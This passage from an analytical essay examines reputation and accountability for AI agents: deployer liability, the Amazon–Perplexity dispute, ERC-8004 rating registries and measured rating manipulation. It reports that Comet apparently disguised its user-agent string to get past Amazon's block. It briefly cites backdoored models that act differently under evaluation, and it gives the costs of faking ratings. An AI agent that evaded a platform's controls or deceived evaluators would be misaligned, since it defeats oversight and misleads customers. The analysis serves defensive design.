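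Kolt is sceptical that deployers can prevent misconduct, because incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all work poorly on agents that act very fast, in great numbers, and for reasons that people cannot interpret. If a deployer can't tell what 500 agents are doing, a penalty will not improve its supervision of them. The penalty may still lead the deployer to run fewer agents or choose a product with a better history, and neither decision requires understanding the software.

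### Who answers at the end of a long chain

Hu and colleagues expect the accountable person to gradually disappear over three stages. In the first, that of today's commercial services, operators can still bear the consequences. In the second, agents hire other agents, and the human at the top becomes a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they hardly understand or control. In the third, no accountable person is left. Their examples are agents created by other agents, launched by blockchain-based organisations, or still running after their owners have abandoned them. Hu and colleagues cite agents on blockchains that already reproduce and control their own money, and they believe the web is moving towards the second and third stages.

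Suppose the freight-data agent buys port prices from a second agent, which gets them from a third, and the third, which the deployer has never heard of, makes them up. Blaming the deployer still does some good, because the deployer's agent chose its supplier and could have checked a few prices. Building contractors answer for their subcontractors on the same principle. The deployer can then seek redress from the second agent's deployer, and so on down the chain. Redress stops at the first party with no record or stake to lose, so a platform could reasonably tell deployers that they hire such agents at their own risk.

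The second stage therefore seems more like a reason to set the size of the penalty carefully than to give up on inheritance. If the deployer could have done nothing about a fault four steps away, a severe penalty will only drive careful people out of the market.

The third stage is a limit on this rule, because an agent with no deployer has no record to inherit. It also gets no inherited credit, so a platform that uses the rule would treat it as an unknown newcomer and could ask for a stake. Abandoned agents are easier to deal with. If a delegated credential expires every month unless the deployer renews it, a forgotten agent soon loses the use of the deployer's name.

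*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a more ambitious answer. As Hu and colleagues describe it, the law would create an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, that AI systems run and humans own. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Because an A-corp would always have a human owner, there would be a human behind the AI system's actions. The proposal also addresses how to decide which collection of models, copies and instructions counts as one actor. Arbel and colleagues expect ownership of money and computing power to settle that over time, because an A-corp would have to organise itself into a lasting entity that has coherent goals and responds sensibly to legal penalties.

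Hu and colleagues welcome the idea as a complement to their own diagnosis, but reply that it only rearranges liability and does not make the agent itself answerable for its reputation. That objection may not matter much to a platform. They also say that ordinary companies' reputations work because shareholders, executives and employees lose something when the company behaves badly. An A-corp's owners would be in a similar position, and a platform could attach a record to the A-corp as it now does to a firm.

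The more serious difficulty is that a deployer could form a new A-corp for each fraud if A-corps were cheap to set up and owners could lose only what they had put in. The cost of a new name would then be the cost of incorporation, and the same cheating condition would apply as to any other disposable account. The proposal would work best if owners had to put in substantial assets, or if platforms could see which A-corps shared an owner.

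### Whether an agent in a customer's account must identify itself

Companies are already in court over AI agents that use their deployers' logins. Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told it that its AI products were not authorised to use Amazon's store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Browsers identify themselves to websites with a line of text called the user-agent string, and Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet's assistant. Kaba accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser, and wrote that when Amazon blocked Comet in August 2025, Perplexity released a version within 24 hours that evaded the block.

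Perplexity's defence amounts to a strong version of the inherited record. In a November 2025 post, reproduced in Sneos (2025), the company wrote that an assistant "must be indistinguishable from you". According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*, the company argued that a user's agent has exactly the user's permissions, and accused Amazon of denying people the right to hire help. The comparison with hired help partly works against Perplexity, because a human assistant who collects a parcel for an employer doesn't usually pretend to be the employer.

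Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. A 2016 ruling about the company Power Ventures favored Amazon. In that case, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that a platform could shut out a third party even when users had willingly shared their logins (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). A district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit paused it within days and threw it out on 4 August.

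The appeals court reasoned that the customer, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's description of the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges limited this reasoning to the meaning of "access" in the hacking laws and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways. Technical details could change the outcome, and the law firm WSGR advises makers of agents to avoid connecting their own servers directly to the sites their customers' agents use.

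Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, but the court left it in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, an assistant from Meta. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see people's passwords and uses them from secure storage.

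A platform can hold a deployer responsible for an agent's actions even if the agent does not identify itself. If a customer's account returns too many parcels, Amazon can restrict the account without knowing who or what ordered them. But if a platform cannot tell when an agent is using its deployer's account, it has to give the agent all the trust the deployer has earned, for every kind of action. The platform cannot set a lower spending limit for the agent, or stop a hijacked agent while leaving its owner free to shop.

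The argument against disclosure is that platforms will use it to keep rivals out. Perplexity says Amazon is trying to suppress a competing product. IAPP's *Amazon, Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* notes that Amazon's letter left room for Comet to continue if it operated openly and followed Amazon's conditions. But Kaba also demanded that Perplexity respect whatever Amazon decided about agents in its store, and in September 2026 Amazon asked Meta to remove the store from Muse. Amazon defends this by comparing shopping agents to food delivery apps, which in its view should respect a restaurant's choice not to take part. An agent's maker therefore has good reason to expect that disclosure will lead to a block. Rules requiring agents to identify themselves would be easier to defend if they also limited the grounds on which a dominant platform could refuse an identified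 agent.

For customers, the move to contract law may matter more than the ruling that indirectly favoured them. The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In a comment on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what legal claims Amazon might now have against people who use Comet. According to the notice that Muse users saw in September, an unauthorised agent breaks conditions "to which our customers have agreed". If Amazon enforced those conditions against a customer, the agent's maker might lose one user, but the customer could lose their account and years of purchase history because of how the agent had shopped.

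## Giving the agent its own record: what the record describes

If a shopper's agent has its own account and ratings, the shopper doesn't risk losing years of purchase history because of how the agent shops. If the agent returns half of what it buys, the platform can restrict the agent and leave the shopper alone. But the agent's software can change completely while the name on the account stays the same, so the platform also has to decide what the ratings describe.

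### Why rate the agent itself

An agent's own ratings are direct evidence of how well it does its job, unlike its deployer's ratings as a consultant. Fifty correct deliveries show a buyer that the agent can read a price table.

Separate records also give good agents from unknown people a chance. Suppose a student with no ratings builds a freight-data agent that works better than the consultant's. If agents inherit records, buyers will prefer the consultant's agent from the first day. If both agents start without a history, the student can win customers by delivering better data.

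This may take only a few sales. Suppose one new freight agent in five is good and delivers correct prices 95% of the time, while the others are right only half the time. A buyer who tries a new agent then has a 59% chance of getting correct prices. If a correct delivery is worth $25 and an incorrect one is worth nothing, the buyer should pay up to $14.75, slightly less than the usual $15. After five correct deliveries in a row, the agent has an 86% chance of being one of the good ones and its next delivery has an 89% chance of being correct, so buyers should now pay up to $22.19.

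A separate record also benefits deployers, because the consultant can lose only the agent's future income. If the agent inherited the consultant's record, the consultant's own rating could fall because the model's maker changed the model overnight, and a consultant who fears that may never try an agent.

That protection also covers deployers who are to blame. If the student's agent had to start again after its five good deliveries, it would earn about $26 less over the next five sales, even if it got every one right. A deployer could therefore profit from a fraud that brought in much more than that.

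### One name, changing software

Hu and colleagues adopt a description that divides an agent into six parts: the model, the software that coordinates its steps, its memory, its instructions, its tools and the context of the current job. The owner can replace any of these without changing the agent's name. Hu and colleagues also cite a 2025 index in which most agents relied on three families of models, so many products differ mainly in the parts around the model.

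*ERC-8004*, the proposed Ethereum standard for registering agents, lets an owner update the file that describes an agent. According to its text, registration cannot guarantee that the advertised capabilities work or are harmless. In a developer forum discussion of the standard, an AI developer objected that an agent's registered identity does not include its model, although different models can behave very differently. Another participant replied that services that depend on a particular model should verify it with technical checks, and that other services could rely on reputation.

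The standard includes a registry for such checks, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed deployment of the registry on the main networks by mid-May 2026. Reputation is a poor substitute for these checks because a change of model makes old ratings unreliable.

### The argument that agents cannot have reputations

Hu and colleagues turn this problem into a general argument against agent reputations. They describe reputation as a loop in which an agent acts, other people judge the action and reward or punish the agent, their judgments form a record, and the record affects who gives the agent its next job. In their view, the loop works for humans because each person has a single body that persists, suffers and is hard to copy.

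The paper compares agents to people with dissociative identity disorder, who have two or more distinct personality states and gaps in memory between them. A credit score for such a person might combine the conduct of states that behave very differently. Courts have never settled who is responsible in these cases, and the paper argues that agents are a harder case because they don't share a body.

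Four features of agents cause the problem. An agent has no fixed boundary, since its owner can swap its parts. It has no stable character either. In one study the paper cites, giving a model a different persona made its output up to six times as toxic. The owner can also erase or edit the agent's memory, so an agent that wrote a convincing apology after a penalty might have no record of either the next day. Anyone who has the software can copy the agent at almost no cost. Hu and colleagues conclude that people cannot tell which agent they are rating, predict its behavior from its past, treat its score as a sign of trustworthiness, or reform it by punishment.

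They list eight conditions that a reputation system needs. The last column of the table below applies them to a deployer who sells through an agent with a separate record.

| Condition | Why an agent may fail it | Does the deployer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The rated party persists | Its parts change under one name | Yes, but customers may not know who the deployer is |
| Past behaviour predicts future behaviour | A new model or new instructions can change how it acts | Partly; careful people tend to stay careful, but they may change software |
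| The same party returns for more dealings | Different software may handle the next sale | Yes, if the deployer plans to keep selling |
| The rated party and the community remember | The owner can wipe its memory | Yes |
| Others can observe the behaviour | It may act differently during tests | Partly; customers see deliveries but not the deployer's decisions |
| Penalties hurt | The model does not learn from them | Yes, through lost income |
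| A new identity is expensive | A fresh copy costs almost nothing | Not if the deployer can open accounts freely |
| Others learn from the penalty | Each copy works in its own context | Yes; other deployers can read the ratings |

The deployer makes up for several of the agent's failings. An agent doesn't need to remember or care about a bad rating if the deployer loses income, works out what went wrong and replaces the model. Hu and colleagues expect accountable deployers to gradually disappear as agents become more independent, but that prediction doesn't apply to a deployer who still collects an agent's earnings.

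Two problems remain even when the deployer is attentive. Old ratings may not predict how new software will behave, and a deployer who can open accounts freely can abandon a bad rating. Separate records for agents make that easier because they hide the deployer, the one party that is hard to replace.

### Whether a bad rating has to hurt

A rating can be useful even if it punishes nobody. In *Seller Reputation*, Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008) give the example of the film *Gigli*, which both had chosen not to see because of what other people said about it. Bad reviews could not improve the film, but they still helped people avoid it.

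Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, uses "trust" when the threat of lost business keeps a seller honest, and "reputation" when buyers only infer from past results what kind of seller they face. An agent's inability to learn from penalties matters only for trust in this sense. Reputation can still help buyers predict how an agent will perform, as long as its software stays similar enough for past results to remain relevant.

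Hu and colleagues anticipate this reply. They argue that silent updates, drifting behaviour and deception make even the forecast misleading. They cite models that behaved well in evaluations but turned harmful when a trigger appeared, even after safety training. Researchers had deliberately trained those models to deceive, so the example shows how badly a forecast can fail but not how often it will. An agent that has delivered correct freight prices 500 times will probably deliver them correctly on the next ordinary order. Its record is much weaker evidence about an order a hundred times larger, which gives the deployer a new reason to cheat.

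The possibility of change can even improve incentives. In one of Cabral's models, a seller stops making an effort once buyers are certain it is competent. If the seller's competence might change in any period, buyers never become certain, and the seller keeps making an effort in every period but the last. A deployer whose customers know that its agent can change has a similar reason to keep showing that the agent works. However, the model assumes that buyers know how often sellers change, and an agent's customers rarely know this.

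### Three ways to launder a record

Hu and colleagues name three ways to exploit the fact that an agent's name isn't tied to particular software. In one, config-swap laundering, the owner changes the software and keeps the name. The software can also change without bad intent, since model providers routinely update their models without notice.

A long record can make it harder to notice that an agent's model has been swapped. Suppose the student's agent makes 50 correct deliveries, and the student then switches it to a cheap model that is right only half the time. A customer who assumed the software never changed and weighted all past deliveries equally would need about 37 more deliveries on average before concluding that the agent was probably poor. A customer who looked only at the last ten ratings would notice the problem much sooner.

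Clean-slate laundering is the paper's term for whitewashing. Cabral uses a model to show how much it can damage trust in new names. Sellers in the model work for two periods and change their names if the first goes badly. If half of all sellers are good, good sellers succeed 90% of the time, and bad sellers succeed 50% of the time, only 42% of new names belong to good sellers.

Friedman and Resnick found that if names are free, newcomers have to accept worse treatment at first, but most cooperation survives. Hu and colleagues overstate this result when they cite it for the claim that cooperation collapses.

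In fork laundering, someone copies a trusted agent, modifies it and runs it under a new name. Researchers have shown that outsiders can reproduce some models' behavior by sending them questions and studying the answers. But if each agent has its own record, the copy starts without ratings, so fork laundering works only if customers trust the copy because it resembles the original.

If an agent has made 500 good deliveries, that record is good evidence that an identical copy is competent, and ignoring it wastes information. But it is no evidence that the copy's new owner is honest. A platform could therefore keep one set of ratings for each version of the software and another for each account that runs it.

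### Constraining agents instead of rating them

Hu and colleagues respond to several objections. One is that models are becoming safer and more stable. They reply that good behaviour belongs to a particular configuration of model, instructions, tools and memory, which the owner can still change. Another is that future models may keep learning after release, and so could learn from penalties. They answer that such a model would also keep changing, which would make its past behaviour a worse guide to what it will do.

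They concede more in their reply about marketplace reviews, where they argue that reviews work because products are physically stable and manufacturers are liable for defects. They say the success of RepuNet, a reputation system tested among simulated agents, likewise depended on stable identities and configurations and an absence of manipulation. If they are right, a platform that could detect changes in an agent's configuration would remove much of the difficulty.

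Hu and colleagues would rather constrain agents in advance than rate them afterwards. They want platforms to tie each agent's identity to its configuration, monitor its actions continuously, and stop it automatically if it departs from its declared behaviour. A platform could, for example, stop an agent that books shipments from sending money to unapproved accounts. Such a control could prevent the first theft, whereas a rating can only help later customers avoid the agent. Constraints would also work on agents that have no deployer.

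Constraints are less useful for judging quality. If nobody has the correct freight price at the time of delivery, a monitor has nothing to compare the agent's answer with. Customers find out later, and ratings let them tell others. The paper's proposal also keeps a role for reputation, since a change of configuration would trigger a "reputation reset".

Continuous monitoring would affect people as well as agents. Hu and colleagues argue that agents have no relevant privacy interests, and that monitoring would check an agent's declared behaviour, not the content of the human interactions it handles. That limit would be hard to guarantee, because an agent's searches and purchases can reveal a great deal about the person it works for.

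### Tying the ratings to a version

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an agent's identity combine, among other things, its operator, its model or software version, its permitted tasks and evidence of its past behaviour. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, describe a system that does part of this, called Binding Agent ID. It relies on a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data behind it. The system computes

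identity = H(program ‖ H(configuration) ‖ user ‖ salt),

where H is the hash function, ‖ joins items together, the program enters as a fingerprint of its own, and the salt is a random number. The configuration can include the model, the instructions, the tool permissions and the safety rules. The user is a person or organisation whose identity someone has verified, but the hash doesn't reveal who they are.

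When the owner updates the agent, they sign the change and the system adds it to a chain of versions. At startup, the agent has to prove that it has loaded the registered version. While it works, it keeps a log and periodically produces evidence that the registered version did the work. A dispute can require a stronger proof about a specific job. Zhang and colleagues think proving every step of a model's reasoning would take too much computation. In their prototype, producing a proof took less than a minute for small amounts of data and about three minutes for 16 kilobytes, but checking one took less than a tenth of a second.

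This works best when deployers run their own models. A deployer who rents a model over the internet usually can't compute its hash and has to trust the company that runs it to report changes.

A platform that detects every change to an agent still has to decide which ones matter. Hu and colleagues would reset an agent's reputation after any change to its model, instructions, tools or memory, although they list the right level of detail as an open question. Memory is a difficult case because an agent that remembers its customers changes its memory with every sale, so under a strict rule it could never build a record.

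Resets also discourage repairs. If fixing a security flaw would cost the student's agent $26 in lost earnings, the student might put it off.

A discount would do less harm. Suppose there is a probability s that an update leaves the agent as reliable as before, and that otherwise the agent is no better than a typical new one. After five correct deliveries and an update, the chance that the next delivery is correct is

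0.89s + 0.59(1 − s).

A small repair with an s of 0.95 would lower the chance from 89% to 87%, and a new model with an s of 0.5 would lower it to 74%. But after ten independent repairs, each with an s of 0.95, the chance that none has affected the agent's reliability is only about 60%. The platform should therefore compare the current version with both the previous one and the one that earned the ratings.

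The length of an edit is a poor guide to how much it will change the agent's behaviour. One new sentence in the instructions could make an honest agent favour a particular supplier. Hu and colleagues also cite research in which training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave on unrelated questions. A platform could give the old and new versions the same test jobs, but the owner might tune the new version to the tests, or the model might recognise them. Ratings from real customers since the last change are better evidence, and a platform could show them next to the overall score.

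### When an agent changes hands

A sale can change who controls an agent without changing its software. In *What's in a Name?*, Tadelis (1999) modelled firms whose only asset is their name. He found that if customers can't see changes of ownership, people will buy and sell names, and that there is no equilibrium in which only good sellers buy good names.

Suppose the student's agent can sell to 100 customers this month before any new ratings appear. Its record lets it charge each of them up to $7.44 more than a new agent could, or $744 in all. Because customers pay in advance, a dishonest buyer of the name would gain the same $744 as an honest one, so raising the price of the name would not keep dishonest buyers out. A dishonest buyer might pay even more if customers trust established agents with larger sums.

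Names can still carry some information in such a market. In Tadelis (2001), *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information*, the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure.

Trade in names might also give a deployer who plans to retire an agent more reason to protect its record, since the deployer could sell the name. But Filipovich (2000) examined this idea in several theoretical economies and found that trade in names did not improve outcomes and could make them worse. In the model in Marvel and Ye's *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation* (2008), high-quality sellers are more likely to be able to sell their trademarks when they retire, but the trade lowers what a good reputation earns them while they work.

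ERC-8004 makes agents easy to sell by registering each one as a token that its owner can transfer. Customers' ratings refer to the token, so the new owner keeps them. The transfer does clear the address that receives the agent's payments, as Xiong and colleagues explain. Gatta and colleagues call this kind of identity a protocol identity, and distinguish it from an economic identity, which would tie the agent to an accountable party.

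Customers are better off here than in Tadelis's model because the blockchain makes transfers public, but they have to know which records to check. Ethereum's *ERC-8217* lets an owner bind an agent to another token, called the master NFT. Whoever buys the master NFT gains control of the agent, but the agent's ownership record under ERC-8004 stays the same, so a customer who checked only that record would miss the sale. An owner could also sell the account's secret keys privately and leave no public trace.

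Many transfers of agents are harmless. Xiong and colleagues found that an account associated with the platform Nookplot had received 6,975 newly registered agents and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses, which suggests it was distributing identities to users. Transfers of agents that already have ratings deserve more attention.

*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed extension of ERC-8004, would ban transfers so that nobody could sell a record to someone who had not earned it. The ban would not stop people from selling keys privately, and it would prevent an honest deployer from openly selling a working business. A discount like the one for software updates would probably work better. The platform could show the date of the sale and give the old ratings less weight until the new owner had earned some of their own.

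## Testing separate records where agents already use them

Agents registered under ERC-8004 already have separate records on public blockchains, where anyone can read every rating and see which account left it. Several research groups have examined these records since the registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Their results show what happens to agents' own ratings when a new account costs almost nothing.

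### Three registries and one rule against rating yourself

The standard has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number, which its owner can transfer, and a link to a file that describes what the agent does and how to reach it. The reputation registry stores ratings. The validation registry is meant to store the results of independent checks, for instance from someone who puts up a stake and repeats the agent's work. Xiong and colleagues did not find this third registry in use on the main networks, so customers depend on ratings.

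The rules on who may leave a rating have loosened. In the first draft of *ERC-8004*, which Marco De Rossi, Davide Crapis and Jordan Ellis published in August 2025, every reviewer had to be a registered agent, and the agent doing the work had to authorise each reviewer in advance. An agent could refuse to authorise customers who might complain, and a deployer could still authorise their own accounts. One participant in the public discussion of *ERC-8004* argued that the requirement "merely inhibits feedback instead of improving its quality", and the version now in use doesn't include it.

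Anyone with a wallet (a blockchain account) can now rate any agent, but, as Xiong and colleagues explain, the reputation registry rejects ratings from the agent's registered owner and from anyone the owner has authorised to operate it. The registry checks only wallet addresses, so if the student with the freight-data agent opens a second wallet and sends it a few cents for fees, that wallet counts as an independent customer. The student's second agent would too, if it had its own wallet.

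### Many registrations, few ratings

Xiong and colleagues collected registrations and ratings up to 13 May 2026 from Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (a separate blockchain with lower fees) and Base (a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum). They found 173,473 registered agents.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
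| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

The second row counts services that owners had listed, so the share of agents with a working service may be even lower. More than half of the agents on Ethereum had no link to a file. A single description, of an "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent", covered 49,187 agents, almost all on BNB Smart Chain.

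Registering a name before an agent is ready isn't dishonest, but the number of registrations is a poor measure of how many agents are available for use. A later count has the same problem. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found 386,665 identities and 527,270 ratings across 26 networks on 3 August 2026. BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the identities but only 2% of the ratings. The two studies can't be used together to calculate a growth rate, because Jin and colleagues counted fewer ratings on that network in August than Xiong's team had in May.

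On Ethereum, only about 5% of agents had any rating in May. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, an independent analysis that OB-David posted on an Ethereum research forum, covered about 34,000 agents registered on Ethereum by 9 June. About 95% had no reviewer, and only 179 had more than one. Most ratings came from ordinary wallets, and agents rarely rated each other. In *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy*, Mafrur and Khusumanegara (2026) studied the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum and found that one reviewer had written 65.8% of the ratings.

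A reader of the forum post replied that agents may work together and judge each other without recording any of it on the blockchain. OB-David agreed that Ethereum's high fees probably keep a good deal of activity off the blockchain, and pointed out that Base has many more ratings. This unrecorded activity is a good reason not to treat the figures as a measure of how much agents trust each other, but knowing about it is less help to a customer who has only the recorded ratings. The ratings on Base also have problems.

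### Numbers that do not measure the same thing

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an average rating must meet to be trusted, and the ratings on these networks failed all four. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale. A few dishonest reviewers must not be able to move the average as far as they like. Each rating must come from a real transaction, and faking the score must cost more than it can earn.

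Reviewers attach a number to a label of their choice. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* reproduces the standard's examples, which include a quality rating of 87 out of 100, a response time of 560 milliseconds and revenue of $560. If a customer averaged the quality rating with the response time, the agent would score 323.5, and a slower response would raise its score.

Comparing only ratings with the same label doesn't always help. On Ethereum, ratings labelled "review" ran from 3 to 100 with a median of 4, apparently because some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100, so a 4 could be excellent or terrible. On Base, 764 ratings were above 100, and 730 of those were revenue figures.

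Xiong's team also compared the scores of 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base. If the scores reflected the agents' quality, agents that scored high on one network should tend to score high on the other. The correlation was 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which leaves little variation to compare, and reviewers on the two networks may have been judging different things. Still, a customer on Base would have learned almost nothing from an agent's score on BNB Smart Chain.

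### How many fake ratings it takes

Suppose an agent has n ratings that average m, and someone wants to move the average to τ with one more rating. They need to submit

(n + 1)τ − nm.

The registry accepts ratings from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸. If an agent has ten ratings averaging 80, a single rating of 190 raises its average to 90. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero.

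An obvious fix is to reject anything above a maximum, vmax. The attacker then has to submit several ratings at the maximum. After k of them, the average is (nm + k × vmax)/(n + k), and setting this equal to τ gives

k = n(τ − m)/(vmax − τ),

rounded up to a whole number. For the agent with ten ratings averaging 80, a target of 90 and a maximum of 100, k = 10 × 10/10 = 10. The ten honest ratings add up to 800 and the ten fake ones to 1,000, and 1,800 divided by 20 is 90.

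Few agents have as many as ten ratings, so the real numbers are smaller. Xiong and colleagues looked only at ratings on a scale of 0 to 100 and found that the median agent on each network needed just one top rating to reach 90. Between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

Damaging a good score is even easier. If an agent has ten ratings averaging 95, one rating of zero lowers the average to 86. If it has a hundred ratings with the same average, six zeros lower it below 90. The ban on rating your own agent doesn't prevent this, because the attacker is a competitor.

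Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average with a median, or with an average that leaves out the most extreme ratings. With a median, an attacker would have to submit roughly as many fake ratings as there are real ones. For the agent with 1,552 ratings, that means about 1,552 fake ratings instead of one. But at about a quarter of a cent per rating on Base, they would cost about $4 in total.

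Separate records make the problem worse because they leave each agent with fewer honest ratings. Suppose a deployer has ten agents with ten honest ratings each, all averaging 80. Ten fake ratings of 100 can raise any one agent's average to 90. If the platform kept all hundred honest ratings in one record, the deployer would need a hundred fake ones to reach 90. That would raise the score of all ten agents at once, but a deployer who plans to cheat may need only one agent with a good score.

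### Little evidence of real customers

Reviewers can attach proof of payment or a link to a completed task. In Xiong and colleagues' data, at least 98.7% of the ratings on each network had neither. Some reviewers might have paid without attaching proof, so the team also looked for payments on Base. They counted any reviewer who had ever made the kind of digital-dollar transfer used by x402, a common system for payments between agents, even if the money went to someone other than the agent under review. Only 6.2% of reviewers had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings.

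Some of the other 94.9% may still be genuine, since a customer might have paid in another currency, paid from a different wallet or used a free service. But a reader can't tell those customers apart from people who never used the agent.

Submitting a rating costs only the network's fee. The median fee was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. The median agent needed one top rating to reach a score of 90, so these are also the median costs of faking that score. On Base, agents whose payments the researchers could identify had received a median of $0.70, 259 times the median cost of a fake rating.

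Past payments are only a rough guide to what a fake score would earn. But a rating that costs a quarter of a cent more than recovers its cost if it brings in one more cent of profit. With so little money involved, much of the odd activity may not be fraud. Mafrur and Khusumanegara suggest that the concentration of ratings they found could come from early testing by developers. If agents start to earn substantial amounts while ratings stay this cheap, people will have a much stronger reason to fake ratings.

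### Tracing reviewers to the same source of money

A new wallet can't pay network fees until it has some of the network's currency, and the first payment into it is public. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's first funds back, sometimes through a chain of wallets, and flagged reviewers whose funds came from the same source. They then removed the flagged reviewers' ratings to see what was left.

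| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Among agents rated by both flagged and unflagged reviewers, the flagged ratings raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum and lowered them by a median of 9 points on BNB Smart Chain. The increase on Ethereum was larger, at about 16 points, for agents with a valid file and a listed service, the agents customers are most likely to hire.

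Shared funding is a good reason for suspicion, because someone who wants fifty fake reviewers has to put money into fifty wallets, and the easiest way is to send it all from one place. But strangers who withdraw money from the same cryptocurrency exchange can also share a first funder, as can a firm's employees or the users of a platform that pays their first fees. The study excluded smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) as funders, but it does not mention excluding exchanges' ordinary wallets.

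The payment proofs suggest that this matters in practice. On Base, 770 ratings came with a proof of payment, and the funding test flagged 713 of them. Of the 770, 669 cited a payment identifier that matched a real payment, so more than 600 ratings were flagged despite citing a real payment. Deployers may have paid their own agents, reviewers may have copied identifiers from other people's payments, or the test may have flagged real customers. Almost all of these payments went through the escrow account of one marketplace, whose customers could easily share a source of funds.

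A party that controls several reviewers may have no connection to the agents it rates. For example, it might be a service that uses several wallets to test thousands of agents automatically. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the network's total. Most of these were scores of 70, and someone trying to promote an agent would probably rate it higher. A customer would still be wrong to count them as the opinions of 20 independent people.

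The case is stronger when reviewers also behave alike. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets did nothing afterwards. Fifty-six had each made exactly eight transactions before their ratings. The wallets are very unlikely to have belonged to 80 separate customers.

### What the standard's authors left to others

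*ERC-8004* warns that fake reviewers can inflate an agent's reputation, and it never presents the raw average as a trustworthy score. The standard relies on other people to build systems that decide which reviewers to believe. Anyone who asks the registry for a summary has to supply a list of reviewers because, as *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* explains, unfiltered results are open to spam from fake accounts. The free choice of labels is also deliberate, since a developer may care about response times and an investor about returns.

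This approach makes the records easier for outsiders to check. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* describes the purpose of such systems as making specific claims auditable. In the research on ERC-8004, for example, outsiders could trace the funding of thousands of reviewers without asking permission, which they could not do on a private marketplace.

This leaves customers dependent on filtering services that barely exist. Xiong and colleagues mention one project, Helixa, that ignores the raw average and calculates its own score for agents on Base, but that score helps only the customers who use it. Public ratings also expose the reviewers. Anyone can list every rating a wallet has left, so a competitor could work out which data a trading firm buys and how often.

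Some developers want to combine ratings from different networks. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* would give each agent one score based on all of them. Xiong and colleagues warn that this would spread manipulation from the weakest network to the rest. Someone who wanted to improve an agent's standing on Ethereum could buy fake ratings on Base for about a twentieth of the price.

Most of these failures would also affect inherited records. If any wallet could rate a deployer, the same fake reviewers could praise deployers too. The evidence therefore counts mainly against letting anyone leave ratings from accounts that cost almost nothing, and only partly against giving each agent its own record.

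### Checks for a platform's own ratings

Xiong and colleagues use their findings to make recommendations for the standard, but they have not yet built or tested what they recommend. A private platform can run most of the same checks on its own data, often more reliably, because it already records who bought what.

The simplest check is for the platform to send every listed agent a test request and hide those that don't answer, along with their scores. The platform should also define the unit and range for each kind of rating and whether higher is better, reject numbers outside the range, and never average different kinds of rating. It can then test whether the scores predict anything, for example by comparing agents' scores on the first of the month with their refunds over the following four weeks. If highly rated agents cause as many refunds as the others, customers are better off without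 the score.

For each agent just below a threshold that matters, such as the score needed to appear on the first page, the platform can calculate k, multiply it by the cost of a fake rating and compare the result with what crossing the threshold is worth. Requiring a purchase before each rating raises that cost by less than the purchase price, because the fake customers are buying from the deployer's own agent. Suppose each purchase costs $15 and the platform keeps 5%. A deployer who needs ten fake ratings spends $150 and gets $142.50 back. The $7.50 lost to the platform plus ten new accounts at 26 cents each comes to $10.10. If a score above 90 brings in an extra $50 a month, the deployer recovers that in about a week.

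The platform could charge for ratings or require a stake that reviewers lose if they lie. Xiong and colleagues want the cost of influencing a score to grow with the money that depends on it. A flat charge would work badly for small sales, because Jin and colleagues found that the average x402 payment on Base was 5.5 cents, and hardly anyone would pay ten cents to review a five-cent purchase. Giving a rating more weight when the reviewer has spent more avoids that problem, but a deployer who buys from their own agent still loses only the commission.

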